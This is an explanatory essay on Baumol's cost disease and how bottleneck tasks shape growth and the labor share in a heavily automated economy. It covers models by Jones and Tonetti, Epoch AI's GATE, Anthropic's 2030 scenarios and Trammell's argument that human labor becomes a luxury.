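# Baumol's Cost Disease and Bottleneck Tasks in an Economy Run Largely by AI

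## How the cost disease works and why it matters for AI

Baumol's cost disease, also known as the Baumol effect, is the tendency of work whose productivity (output per hour) grows slowly to become more expensive relative to everything else. A barber cuts about as much hair in a day as a barber did a century ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. Barbers' wages have still risen along with factory wages, because few people would cut hair for 1920 pay when they could earn today's pay in a factory. Customers pay for the higher wages through more expensive haircuts. If they keep getting haircuts despite the higher price, a growing share of their spending also goes to barbers, and the term covers this increase too. The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in the 1960s, at first with William Bowen. Economists have since used it to explain the rising cost of schools, hospitals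 and city government.

The same idea is now central to a dispute about AI. If AI makes a large part of all work very cheap, the remaining work becomes relatively expensive, and much depends on who does it and whether it stays hard to speed up. People might keep doing this work and earn well from it, though its slow productivity growth might also limit growth in the whole economy. Or machines might eventually do this work too.

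### What Baumol and Bowen saw in the performing arts

Baumol and Bowen began with a narrow question about why orchestras, theaters, and opera and dance companies never had enough money. In *On the Performing Arts* (1965), they asked whether the cause was historical accident, mismanagement and poor institutions, or something fundamental in the economic order. For their book *Performing Arts* (1966), they gathered records of costs, ticket sales and donations, and concluded that the financial pressure was growing and was no accident. Time magazine, reporting on the study the week after it came out, put the combined deficit of the American performing arts outside Broadway at about $25 million a year, growing by 6 to 8 percent annually. Bad managers, stage unions and expensive stars played only a minor part in the problem.

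Baumol and Bowen thought the main cause was the technology of live performance. Output per hour across the economy had risen by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century, a rate that doubles it about every 35 years. A carmaker that raises wages by 2 percent while its workers produce 2 percent more per hour pays no more for the labor in each car. An orchestra that matches the raise pays its players 2 percent more for each concert, because it sells their labor itself. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes the book's best-known illustration, in which a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes four players a total of three hours of work, and nobody has found a way to reduce that.

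Baumol still explained the cost disease in much the same way some thirty years later. In the Symphony Orchestra Institute's interview *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, he compared a half-hour Haydn symphony for 30 musicians with a car. The symphony takes 15 hours of labor to perform, as it did in the eighteenth century, while the labor needed to make a car falls by over 3 percent each year. If musicians' and car workers' wages rise together, the price of the concert measured in cars doubles in a little over two decades.

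The obvious objection is that a recording lets one performance reach millions of listeners. The economist Peter Albin, reviewing *Performing Arts*, thought that records, films and broadcasts made things worse for live companies, because these fast-growing industries competed for the same customers and pushed up the pay of supporting staff. Recording is a cure only for listeners who are content with it, and for them music has become almost free. Someone who wants four people playing in the room still has to pay for three hours of work, at whatever wage the rest of the economy sets. Much of the later argument about AI concerns the same choice across a wider range of services.

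### Baumol's model of unbalanced growth

A year after the book, *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) generalized the point to whole economies. Baumol sorted activities by the role labor plays in them. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of labor went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting those hours. People judge the quality of teaching partly by the amount of labor, so a class of 50 small children worries parents however good the equipment is. Baumol granted that the difference was one of degree, but he insisted that an activity's place on the scale came from its technology and was not a passing accident of its history.

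The model has a slow sector and a fast one. Output in the slow sector is a·L₁, where L₁ is the number of workers and a is constant. Output in the fast sector is b·L₂·e^(rt), so output per worker grows at the rate r. Workers can move between sectors, so both pay the same wage, which also grows at r. The cost of one unit is the wage divided by output per worker. This cost stays constant in the fast sector, because the wage and output per worker grow at the same rate, but it rises without limit in the slow sector, because only the wage grows. This is Baumol's first proposition, and it holds whatever buyers want.

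His other results depend on what buyers do. If they always split their spending between the two products in the same ratio, the slow sector keeps its share of spending, but its output falls toward zero relative to the fast sector's. If they instead keep buying the two products in the same physical proportions, whether out of need, because they grow richer and want more of the slow product, or because a government subsidizes it, workers have to move to the slow sector. If L is the whole workforce and K is the ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers at the start, the number left in the fast sector is L/(1 + K·e^(rt)), which shrinks toward zero. With a constant workforce, the growth rate of total output becomes r/(1 + K·e^(rt)), which also shrinks toward zero.

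The economy's growth rate is r multiplied by the fraction of workers still in the fast sector. If r is 2 percent and each sector starts with half the workers, the economy first grows at 1 percent a year. Growth slows to about 0.66 percent after 35 years and about 0.24 percent after a century, even though productivity in the fast sector keeps rising at 2 percent a year.

Baumol's model contains two effects that are easy to confuse. Spending shifts toward the slow sector, which determines who earns what, and aggregate growth falls. In his model the first effect causes the second, because aggregate growth is a weighted average of the sectors' growth rates and the slow sector's weight keeps rising. This link would weaken if activities regularly moved from the slow sector to the fast one. The model leaves out that possibility, which matters a good deal for AI.

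Neither effect is automatic. Baumol's own examples all had the same cost problem, but their outcomes depended on how readily buyers would do without the good or service. Families kept paying for college as tuition rose, so higher education absorbed a growing share of their incomes. Large stately houses needed as much labor per room as ever, and as servants' wages rose, even the wealthy mostly gave up such houses. Fine handmade pottery survived as a small luxury trade.

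### A worked example: goods and care

A simple example of the mechanism is an economy of 100 workers that produces goods and care. People want the two in equal amounts, and a unit of one is useless without a unit of the other. At first, each worker can produce one unit of either, so 50 people make goods, 50 provide care, and the economy produces 50 pairs.

Now let goods productivity rise tenfold while care stays as it was. To keep the amounts equal, about 9 workers make goods and 91 give care, and output is about 91 pairs. Since every worker earns the same wage and wages are the only cost, care also takes about 91 percent of spending. Further tenfold improvements do much less:

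| Goods per worker | Workers making goods | Workers giving care | Pairs produced | Care's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9% |

The first tenfold improvement in goods productivity raises output by 82 percent, the second by 9 percent and the third by less than 1 percent. No improvement in goods productivity can raise output above 100 pairs, because 100 people can give only 100 units of care.

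Everyone in this economy has nearly twice as much of both goods and care as at the start. Care is "expensive" only in the sense that a unit of it now trades for ten goods, or a hundred. Coey (2025) makes this point about AI, arguing that aggregate growth can stagnate even as broad sectors change radically and living standards rise substantially. Baumol later imagined an extreme case, recounted by New Music USA, in which one week of labor and one dollar could meet the whole world's yearly demand for everything except art. The other 51 weeks of labor and all the remaining wealth would then be available for art, which would be good for musicians.

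The results in the table depend on the assumption that people want goods and care in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which buyers reduce the quantity of care relative to goods when the relative price of care rises by 1 percent. In the table σ is zero because buyers never adjust these proportions. If σ is between zero and one, the relative quantity of care falls by a smaller percentage than its relative price rises, so care's share of spending still goes up. If σ is exactly one, the two changes offset each other and the share stays the same. If σ is above one, the quantity falls by a larger percentage than the price rises, so the share goes down.

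The value of σ makes a large difference. If spending again starts out equal and goods productivity rises tenfold, care's share of spending climbs to 76 percent when σ is one half, stays at 50 percent when σ is one, and falls to 9 percent when σ is two. Output also has a ceiling only when σ is below one. When σ is one half, output can eventually reach four times its starting level, compared with twice in the table, but no more. When σ is one or higher, cheaper goods can raise output without limit. A dispute about how much AI will do for growth can therefore depend on the value of σ alone, which later work tries to estimate.

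### From sectors to tasks

Research on automation usually divides the economy more finely than Baumol did, into tasks. A task is one of the pieces of work that must be combined to produce something, whether a person or a machine does it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the example of farming, where tilling the soil is one task and planting the seed is another. People once tilled by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor, but the task has stayed the same. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker.

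This division into tasks separates two kinds of substitution that a remark like "AI will replace workers" tends to blur. Within a task, a machine can replace a person completely, as the tractor replaced the man with the hoe. But one task may hardly substitute for another, since no amount of extra tilling makes up for seed that nobody planted. σ describes this second kind of substitution. When it is well below one, economists say that the economy has weak links, because its scarcest tasks limit total output. A bottleneck task is one without which output cannot keep growing, such as care in the example above.

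### What changes when machines earn the income

One of Baumol's simplifications has to be dropped before his model is of much use for studying AI. He assumed that all costs other than wages could be ignored, which he admitted was "patently unrealistic" but convenient. In his economy, and in the table above, workers therefore receive all the income at every stage, and only its division among them can change.

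The labor share is the part of total income paid for human work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, computers, buildings and other capital. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if each task is done entirely by people or entirely by machines, the labor share equals the share of spending that goes to the tasks people still do. Baumol's shift in spending toward tasks where productivity grows slowly therefore raises the labor share if people do those tasks.

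Suppose the goods-and-care economy now has machines that cost almost nothing to run and can make 80 goods. A person can still make one good by hand, so ten people make goods and 90 give care, which gives the economy 90 pairs. Goods and care have the same price because a worker can switch between them. The machines' owners sell 80 units and the workers sell 100, so the labor share is 100 out of 180, or about 56 percent.

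If the number of machines doubles, they could make 160 goods, but 100 people can give only 100 units of care, so 60 of those goods would go unused. Owners undercut one another to sell what they can, the price of goods falls almost to nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people who give care. The owners were better off with half as many machines. Income shifts this sharply because the example assumes fixed proportions. With σ at one half, the change would be gradual but in the same direction.

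Suppose someone then builds a machine that gives care as well as a person does, at a tenth of the wage. Once there are enough of these machines, no carer can charge much more than the machine costs. Care may still take most of what people spend, but the money now goes to the machines' owners. The limit of 100 pairs also disappears, because it was set by the number of people, and an economy can always build more machines.

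AI therefore pushes the labor share both up and down. Better or more plentiful machines in tasks that are already automated make those tasks cheaper and shift spending toward work done by people. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) notes that on the usual Baumol logic this force, left to itself, would drive the capital share to zero. Automating further tasks takes work away from people and raises the capital share. Aghion and colleagues describe a race between these two forces and work out one path on which they balance. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, yet labor still earns around two-thirds of GDP in the long run and growth stays steady. They say that economists do not know enough about how automation proceeds to tell which force will be stronger.

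### The dispute

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about where it leads. Some expect human tasks to remain economically important. The Stanford economist Charles Jones argued in slides for a talk, Jones (2025), that people will do whatever AI does not, so wages can remain high "at least for a while", and that a richer society may choose to value arts, music and sports that involve people. Others, sometimes the same people, stress that bottlenecks slow growth. Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed growth up, but remarkably slowly until machines take over the last bottleneck tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this emphasis on bottlenecks is the main reason economists forecast so much less growth than AI researchers do. A third camp expects both effects to vanish because no task will stay human permanently. *Moravec's Paradox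 and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which the labor share falls to zero as compute, the total computing capacity available to run AI, keeps growing. The share settles above zero only if machines cannot do some necessary work, such as physical labor, at any finite cost. The disagreement also matters for more than income. Writers on gradual disempowerment fear that people will lose their influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces their participation step by step, without any sudden takeover. They argue in part that institutions have served people because they needed people's work, and bottleneck tasks that only humans can do would preserve some of that need for as long as they lasted.

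## The case that hard-to-automate tasks hold back growth

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and he asks what would happen if machines could do every task that people can. But he expects growth to speed up a lot only once machines take over the vast majority of weak links, the hard-to-automate tasks that limit total output. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. Jones adds that harm could arrive sooner than the gains, because breaking a single essential link, for instance by hacking the financial system, damages everything that depends on it.

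The historical record gives Jones some support. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electric power, combustion engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived during that time. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, stresses that none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. Perhaps each great invention only kept growth from falling, and AI will do the same for a while longer. In his slides for the essay, Jones calls this reading pessimistic but possible. But he guesses that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

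### Why steady growth suggests weak links

Growth and the share of income that goes to machines both stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century, which simple theories of automation have trouble explaining. Aghion and colleagues begin with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals one. Income per person in this model grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of technical progress and α is the machines' share of income. If g is 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent a year when α is one-third and 3 percent when α is two-thirds. Two centuries of automation should therefore have raised both α and growth.

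Setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below one removes the conflict, because cheaper machines then lower the capital share while new automation raises it. Growth can therefore stay steady even when machines do almost everything, since it depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." Aghion and colleagues show that the same constraint can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research. But they assume that productivity within each task never changes and that the pace of automation is set outside the model. Jones and Tonetti let machines and people improve at different rates, and their model determines the pace of automation.

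### Jones and Tonetti's model

Total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task i:

Y = Z · (Σ αᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The weights αᵢ allow some tasks to matter more than others, and Z covers everything else that raises productivity, such as better product quality. Because σ is below one, the exponent on Yᵢ is negative, so a scarce task adds a lot to the sum and a plentiful one adds almost nothing. The outer exponent is also negative, so a larger sum means lower output. If every task but one had infinite output and the weights were equal, the economy would produce exactly as much as the remaining task allowed.

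Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes. One machine produces ψₖ units of the task and costs r to rent, while one worker produces ψₗ units and earns the wage w. Firms use the machine when ψₖ/r is at least ψₗ/w, meaning a dollar spent on the machine buys at least as much of the task as a dollar spent on the worker. Suppose a clerk costs $40 an hour and processes 20 forms, while a machine costs $10 an hour. The firm switches once the machine can process 5 forms an hour, since each form then costs $2 either way. If the clerk's wage doubles, the machine needs to process only 2.5 forms an hour, so rising wages can lead firms to automate a task even if the machine never gets better at it.

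When a firm switches from a clerk to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterward, because the machine keeps improving faster than the clerk would have. Better machines raise growth only in proportion to the capital share, which shrinks as automated tasks get cheaper. To keep benefiting from fast-improving machines, an economy has to keep automating new tasks.

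### What free software or free thinking would add

Before turning to the long run, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some fixed group of tasks. Let s be the share of spending that goes to the group. In this production function, a group's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. Unlimited output makes the group's part of the sum vanish and leaves a fraction 1 − s of it. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so output rises by the factor

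(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, at about a third, or half of what labor earns. They set σ at 0.3, a value they base on studies of how readily capital replaces labor. The formula then gives these gains in GDP:

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
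|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti report 18 percent for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 19. According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's essay also gives 19 percent, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs to the economy. The formula produces that result at σ = 0.2, so Jones seems to assume tighter bottlenecks in the essay than he and Tonetti do in the paper.

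These numbers are small partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that the people whose work became free do nothing afterward. In the previous section's goods-and-care economy, such people moved into care, and output could double. The formula would give no gain for that economy. If displaced workers and equipment can move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as those already there, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ), and free cognitive work adds 78 percent to GDP at σ = 0.3. Spread over twenty years, a gain of 19 percent adds a little under one percentage point to annual growth, and a gain of 78 percent adds almost three.

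Neither figure is a good forecast, because programmers will neither all become competent electricians nor all sit idle. Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers move into the remaining tasks, so the 19 percent is best read as the effect before anyone changes jobs. Their main point is that whatever remains scarce limits output. Even in the generous version, infinitely productive thinking less than doubles GDP.

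### Three long-run outcomes

What happens in the long run depends on how productive machines can become at the hardest tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities:

| | Tasks left to people | Labor share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete automation | A fixed few, permanently | Rises to 100% | Falls toward 0.5% a year |
| Middle case | Ever fewer, but never none | Settles near 64% | Keeps accelerating for a long time |
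| Full automation | None after some date | Falls to zero | Explodes |

Under incomplete automation, machines can never do some necessary tasks. Jones and Tonetti think some work will probably stay human for several decades or more, such as calming an old person with dementia who wakes up confused at night, replacing the wiring in a building under renovation and teaching a kindergarten class. Growth first speeds up as machines take over everything else. Eventually the automated tasks become so cheap that they bring in almost no income, and output grows only as fast as people improve at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. At that rate incomes double about every 140 years instead of every 35. The economy would be far richer than today's by the time growth slowed this much.

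Full automation requires only that machines can do every task, however unproductively. As wages rise, even a poor machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Once the last task is automated, labor's share of income drops to zero and the economy consists of machines that produce more machines, which keep increasing in both number and quality.

In this model, people come to earn all the income only in an economy whose growth has nearly stopped, because the work that machines cannot do keeps spending flowing to people but also keeps output from growing faster than the population. Relying on permanent bottlenecks to protect human incomes therefore means accepting slow growth. Full automation might bring explosive growth, but people would then need a way to live without wages.

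The middle case weakens this link. People always do some work, but the set of tasks they do shrinks toward nothing. New automation and cheaper machines offset each other, so the capital share stays near 36 percent while growth keeps speeding up. An economy could therefore have both fast growth and a large labor share, but this result requires the productivity of machines to fall smoothly to zero exactly at the last task. If it stops slightly above zero, machines eventually do every task, and if it reaches zero a little earlier, people keep some tasks forever. Jones and Tonetti use the middle case as their baseline, but they say that past data do not show which case will hold.

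A similar logic applies within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argued that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones argues in his slides that this happened because radiologists do more than read scans, and automating three-quarters of a job can raise the value of the rest. If AI automates every task in a job, as he expects for Uber drivers, pay falls.

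### How fast growth accelerates in the simulations

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to estimate when these outcomes would occur. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks, output rises, and research receives more money. But ideas also get harder to find, which works against this loop. With the values Jones and Tonetti take from earlier studies, an economy that has doubled its stock of ideas needs eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same rate.

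They run the model with two sets of numbers. The first treats AI as a continuation of past automation and uses data from the whole US private business sector, where they estimate that machine productivity grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Growth in income per person then rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. The paths for full, incomplete and middle-case automation are indistinguishable for about 75 years. If this version is right, economists will not be able to tell from growth figures over the next few decades whether any tasks will always require people.

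The other set treats AI as a break with the past and assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the model produces it because nothing in the model stops the acceleration. It leaves out land and natural resources, which would eventually limit growth.

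The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at twice its usual rate, which did not happen in the US, so its date for the explosion is better read as a delay of about forty years from the time when machines throughout the economy begin to improve like computers. A simple formula for explosive growth with the same starting rate gives 23 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the difference to weak links. On this view, bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion, but they postpone it by a couple of decades, which matters a great deal for how well people can prepare.

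### The measurements behind the simulations

The simulation results all depend on an estimate of how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about a hundred essential tasks for each industry, such as attaching tires in car manufacturing, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. They averaged the answers and conclude that machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

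From this rate they infer how much faster machines improved than people. They also estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the sector's later productivity growth would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as fast. This is their best evidence that growth requires removing weak links, not just improving machines at the tasks they already do.

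The evidence is fragile. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, the rate at which machines outpace people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Nearly all growth would then come from other kinds of progress. In their January 2026 draft, they called the ChatGPT estimates "the key 'weak link' in our results so far." The printed instructions for the car industry include a direction to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably left over from the agricultural version. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the queries many times, which would show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent but not whether they are correct.

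A small error could also change the model's long-run prediction, so the slow start is a more reliable result than any claim about where the economy ends up. In the middle case, the long-run outcome depends on Φ, which measures how strongly automation and research reinforce each other. Growth explodes if Φ is above one and otherwise settles at nΦ/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ as 2.06 with the computer numbers and 0.95 with the private business numbers. With population growing by 1 percent a year, 0.95 implies that even "business as usual" eventually leads to growth of 19 percent a year, though it takes a very long time to get there. Their approximate formula for Φ puts the dividing line between the two outcomes at an automation rate of 1.75 percent a year, almost exactly ChatGPT's 1.7.

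The figures have also changed between drafts. The January draft put the income gain by 2060 at 19 percent, and the March draft put it at 13 percent. The figures had apparently changed again by July. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique on an investment blog, cites a σ of 0.2 and a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, compared with just under 10 percent in the March draft.

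Critics of the model object mainly to what it leaves out, rather than to its arithmetic. Coey points out that research in the model raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are largest. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development in particular. And it bases the difficulty of finding ideas on past decades, although AI might change that. Coey was writing about the January draft, but the March draft has the same three features. All three probably make the model's projected growth too slow. Jones and Tonetti could reply that the computer numbers already allow for a sharp break with history, but those numbers speed everything up without directing research toward the tasks that limit output.

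Bayesian Investor accepts the framework but disputes the timing. Once machines can do general physical work as well as a typical person, human labor is no longer the bottleneck, so σ no longer indicates how much it holds back output. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, despite remaining limits such as energy. The forecast assumes that a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, observed mostly in cognitive work, will extend to physical work. Without that assumption, there is little reason to accept the growth figure.

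### When AI does the research

The strongest case for explosive growth relies on faster research, because better ideas raise productivity everywhere. But research also consists of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Developing a cancer drug may involve finding a harmful mutation, working out the structure of a protein, designing a compound that interferes with it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, made the second step far faster, but the compound still has to go through trials.

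In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much a laboratory with a fixed budget gains when its machines improve. The gain depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how poorly tasks substitute for one another. When machines get 1 percent better, the rate of progress rises by 1 percent multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If a laboratory spends a fifth of its budget on AI and other equipment, machines that are 10 percent better speed up its progress by about 2 percent. As the machines keep improving, their tasks take up less of the budget, so each further improvement helps less.

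His formula also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose that σ between research tasks is one half and that machines start out just as cost-effective as researchers. If AI then becomes infinitely good at half of the tasks, research goes at most four times as fast, because the laboratory spends its whole budget on the other half. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is 100 times as fast. Research can therefore progress very fast despite bottlenecks, provided that few tasks remain out of AI's reach. Extending AI to another research task can matter much more than making it smarter at the tasks it already does. Jones also warns of "double bottlenecks" that would further limit the effect on the whole economy.

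Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model an economy where innovations in different fields reinforce one another. As Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) summarize it in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, growth in that model can explode despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's middle case, with σ at 0.3, when Φ is above one, and faster automation raises Φ. σ alone doesn't determine the outcome in either model, and the two teams disagree mainly about how fast the scarce tasks disappear.

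*GATE* (2025), a model by the research organization Epoch AI, ties the speed of automation to investment in AI. Money spent on chips, data centers and research increases "effective compute," which is computing capacity adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, with more digital workers on each, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation depends on a general stock of ideas, which grows slowly because ideas get harder to find. In *GATE*, an economy can speed up automation by building more computers, so the expectation of large profits from automation can hasten it.

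Epoch AI's *GATE* model includes several bottlenecks. Tasks can be poor substitutes for one another, building up capital quickly is costly, and users can add limits on energy or a fixed resource such as land. Users also choose how much compute full automation requires, which largely determines how long human bottlenecks last. The model is therefore more useful for seeing what an assumption implies than as independent evidence that growth will explode. It ignores progress from research outside AI and the supply of training data, and its simple list of tasks never changes. It also assumes that an all-knowing planner chooses all investment, which no real company or government can do.

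### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the question of explosive growth and models the US economy only up to 2030. It was written for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Charles Jones and Anton Korinek had previously worked on the slow and the explosive models respectively. They and their colleagues set σ at 0.5 and assume that AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. They also make assumptions about how much of this work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it raises productivity, and they attach no probability to any scenario.

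| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
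| Wages in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI roughly doubles productivity in work that accounted for about 18 percent of GDP, and GDP rises by 32 percent. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rise of only 19 percent, even with infinite productivity in a third of GDP. Part of the difference arises because bottlenecks are weaker when σ is 0.5 and displaced workers can move to other jobs, but most of it comes from investment. By 2030 the economy has 56 percent more capital than it would without AI, while productivity, measured as output from a given amount of labor and capital, is only 13 percent higher. A calculation that holds capital fixed misses most of the gain in GDP.

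Cheaper cognitive work increases demand for construction workers, electricians and others who do the weak-link tasks that AI does not automate. In the extreme scenario, their pay ends up a third higher than without AI. But they are a minority of workers, and total wages in cognitive occupations fall by 31 percent. Labor income as a whole is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Across the three scenarios, faster growth comes with a lower labor share of income, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's comparison of full and incomplete automation.

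How much workers gain also depends on how quickly the economy can add machines. In the substantial scenario, machines stay scarce and their owners can charge more for them, so the average wage before accounting for unemployment ends up only 1.9 percent higher than without AI. It would be 5.5 percent higher if new capital were available without limit at the usual return. Some of labor's loss by 2030 may therefore be temporary, if AI does not keep taking over new tasks while the supply of machines catches up.

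Research adds little to growth in the model. Korinek and colleagues assume that it receives a fixed share of GDP with or without AI, so a larger economy spends more on it, but even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher by 2030. Ideas take years to accumulate, and in the model new ideas don't lead to further automation of tasks. Any self-improvement by AI is included only in the productivity gains assumed at the outset. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably too low. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public summary of the work, reports that more than one outside economist made a similar objection.

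The scenarios also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they end in 2030. In the model, many people who leave cognitive jobs move into manual work, and rising manual wages support what remains of the labor share. Capable robots would remove both that support and one of the main limits on growth.

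## The case that people will keep paying for human work

Robots that could do every job as well as a person would not necessarily put everyone out of work, because customers sometimes want a person. A live concert needs human performers even if a machine could play the same notes. Such goods and services are human-intrinsic, meaning that buyers value them partly because a person provides them. This preference could last indefinitely, even if machines catch up with people in ability.

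The economist Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), shows how a taste for human work could leave people with nearly all the income in a fully automated economy. He doubts that it will, and he raises most of the serious objections himself.

### A mild preference with a large effect

Trammell imagines an economy with two kinds of goods, those that machines provide (K) and those that need human labor (L). A typical person's well-being is

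u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Well-being from machine goods rises toward a ceiling of 10 units, and well-being from human services rises toward a ceiling of 1. Nobody needs human services to live well, and the first one adds only a tenth as much well-being as the first machine good.

What people will pay for something depends on how much one more unit would add. Another machine good adds 10e^(−K), which shrinks quickly as K grows. Another unit of human work adds e^(−L), which hardly changes, because a population has only so many working hours. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to these amounts, so the labor share is

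L·e^(−L) / (L·e^(−L) + 10K·e^(−K))

With L fixed at 1, the labor share changes as follows:

| Machine goods (K) | Well-being from one more machine good | Machine goods that trade for one unit of human work | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 810 | 99% |

When K is 10, people get about 94 percent of their well-being from machine goods but spend 99 percent of their income on human services. They already have nearly all the machine goods they could enjoy, so they will pay almost nothing for another.

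The labor share also falls from 29 percent when K is 0.1 to 9 percent when K is 1, and then rises. A falling labor share in the early years of automation would therefore not refute the argument.

Trammell shows that the long-run result is the same under any formula that puts a ceiling on what machine goods can add to well-being. The dividing line is where each doubling of machine goods halves the value of one more, so that total spending on them stays constant. Labor's share rises if the value falls faster than that and shrinks if it falls more slowly. Most objections to the argument are reasons to expect the value to fall more slowly.

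Human services are also a luxury in this model. Suppose the economy has 5 units of machine goods and 1 unit of human work per person. Someone with an average income then spends 52 percent of it on human services, compared with 68 percent for someone with twice the average and 81 percent for someone with ten times the average. Anyone with less than 38 percent of the average buys none. So if everyone gets richer, the share of spending that goes to human work can rise even if human work becomes no scarcer relative to machine goods.

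### Why the usual models leave this out

Models of automation usually have a single product, "output," which people can either consume or turn into machines. Making one more machine always means giving up one unit of consumption. In such a model, labor can keep a large share of income only if it remains a bottleneck for everything, including the production of machines. That is hard to believe once robots can build robots, unless buyers care whether people helped build the machines that make other machines. A shortage of labor would also slow growth in the number of machines, and so delay the abundance that makes human work relatively valuable.

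Most of these models also assume that rich and poor people divide their spending the same way, which rules out luxuries. Economists make this assumption largely for convenience, because without it they can't coherently add different goods into one total.

Trammell models consumption separately from the building of machines, and people are scarce only as providers of things that other people consume. Suppose machines spend a fraction s of their time building more machines, each could build A new ones a year working full time, and a fraction δ wears out each year. The number of machines then grows at the rate sA − δ, which does not depend on human labor. If s is a fifth, A is two and δ is a tenth, the number grows by 30 percent a year.

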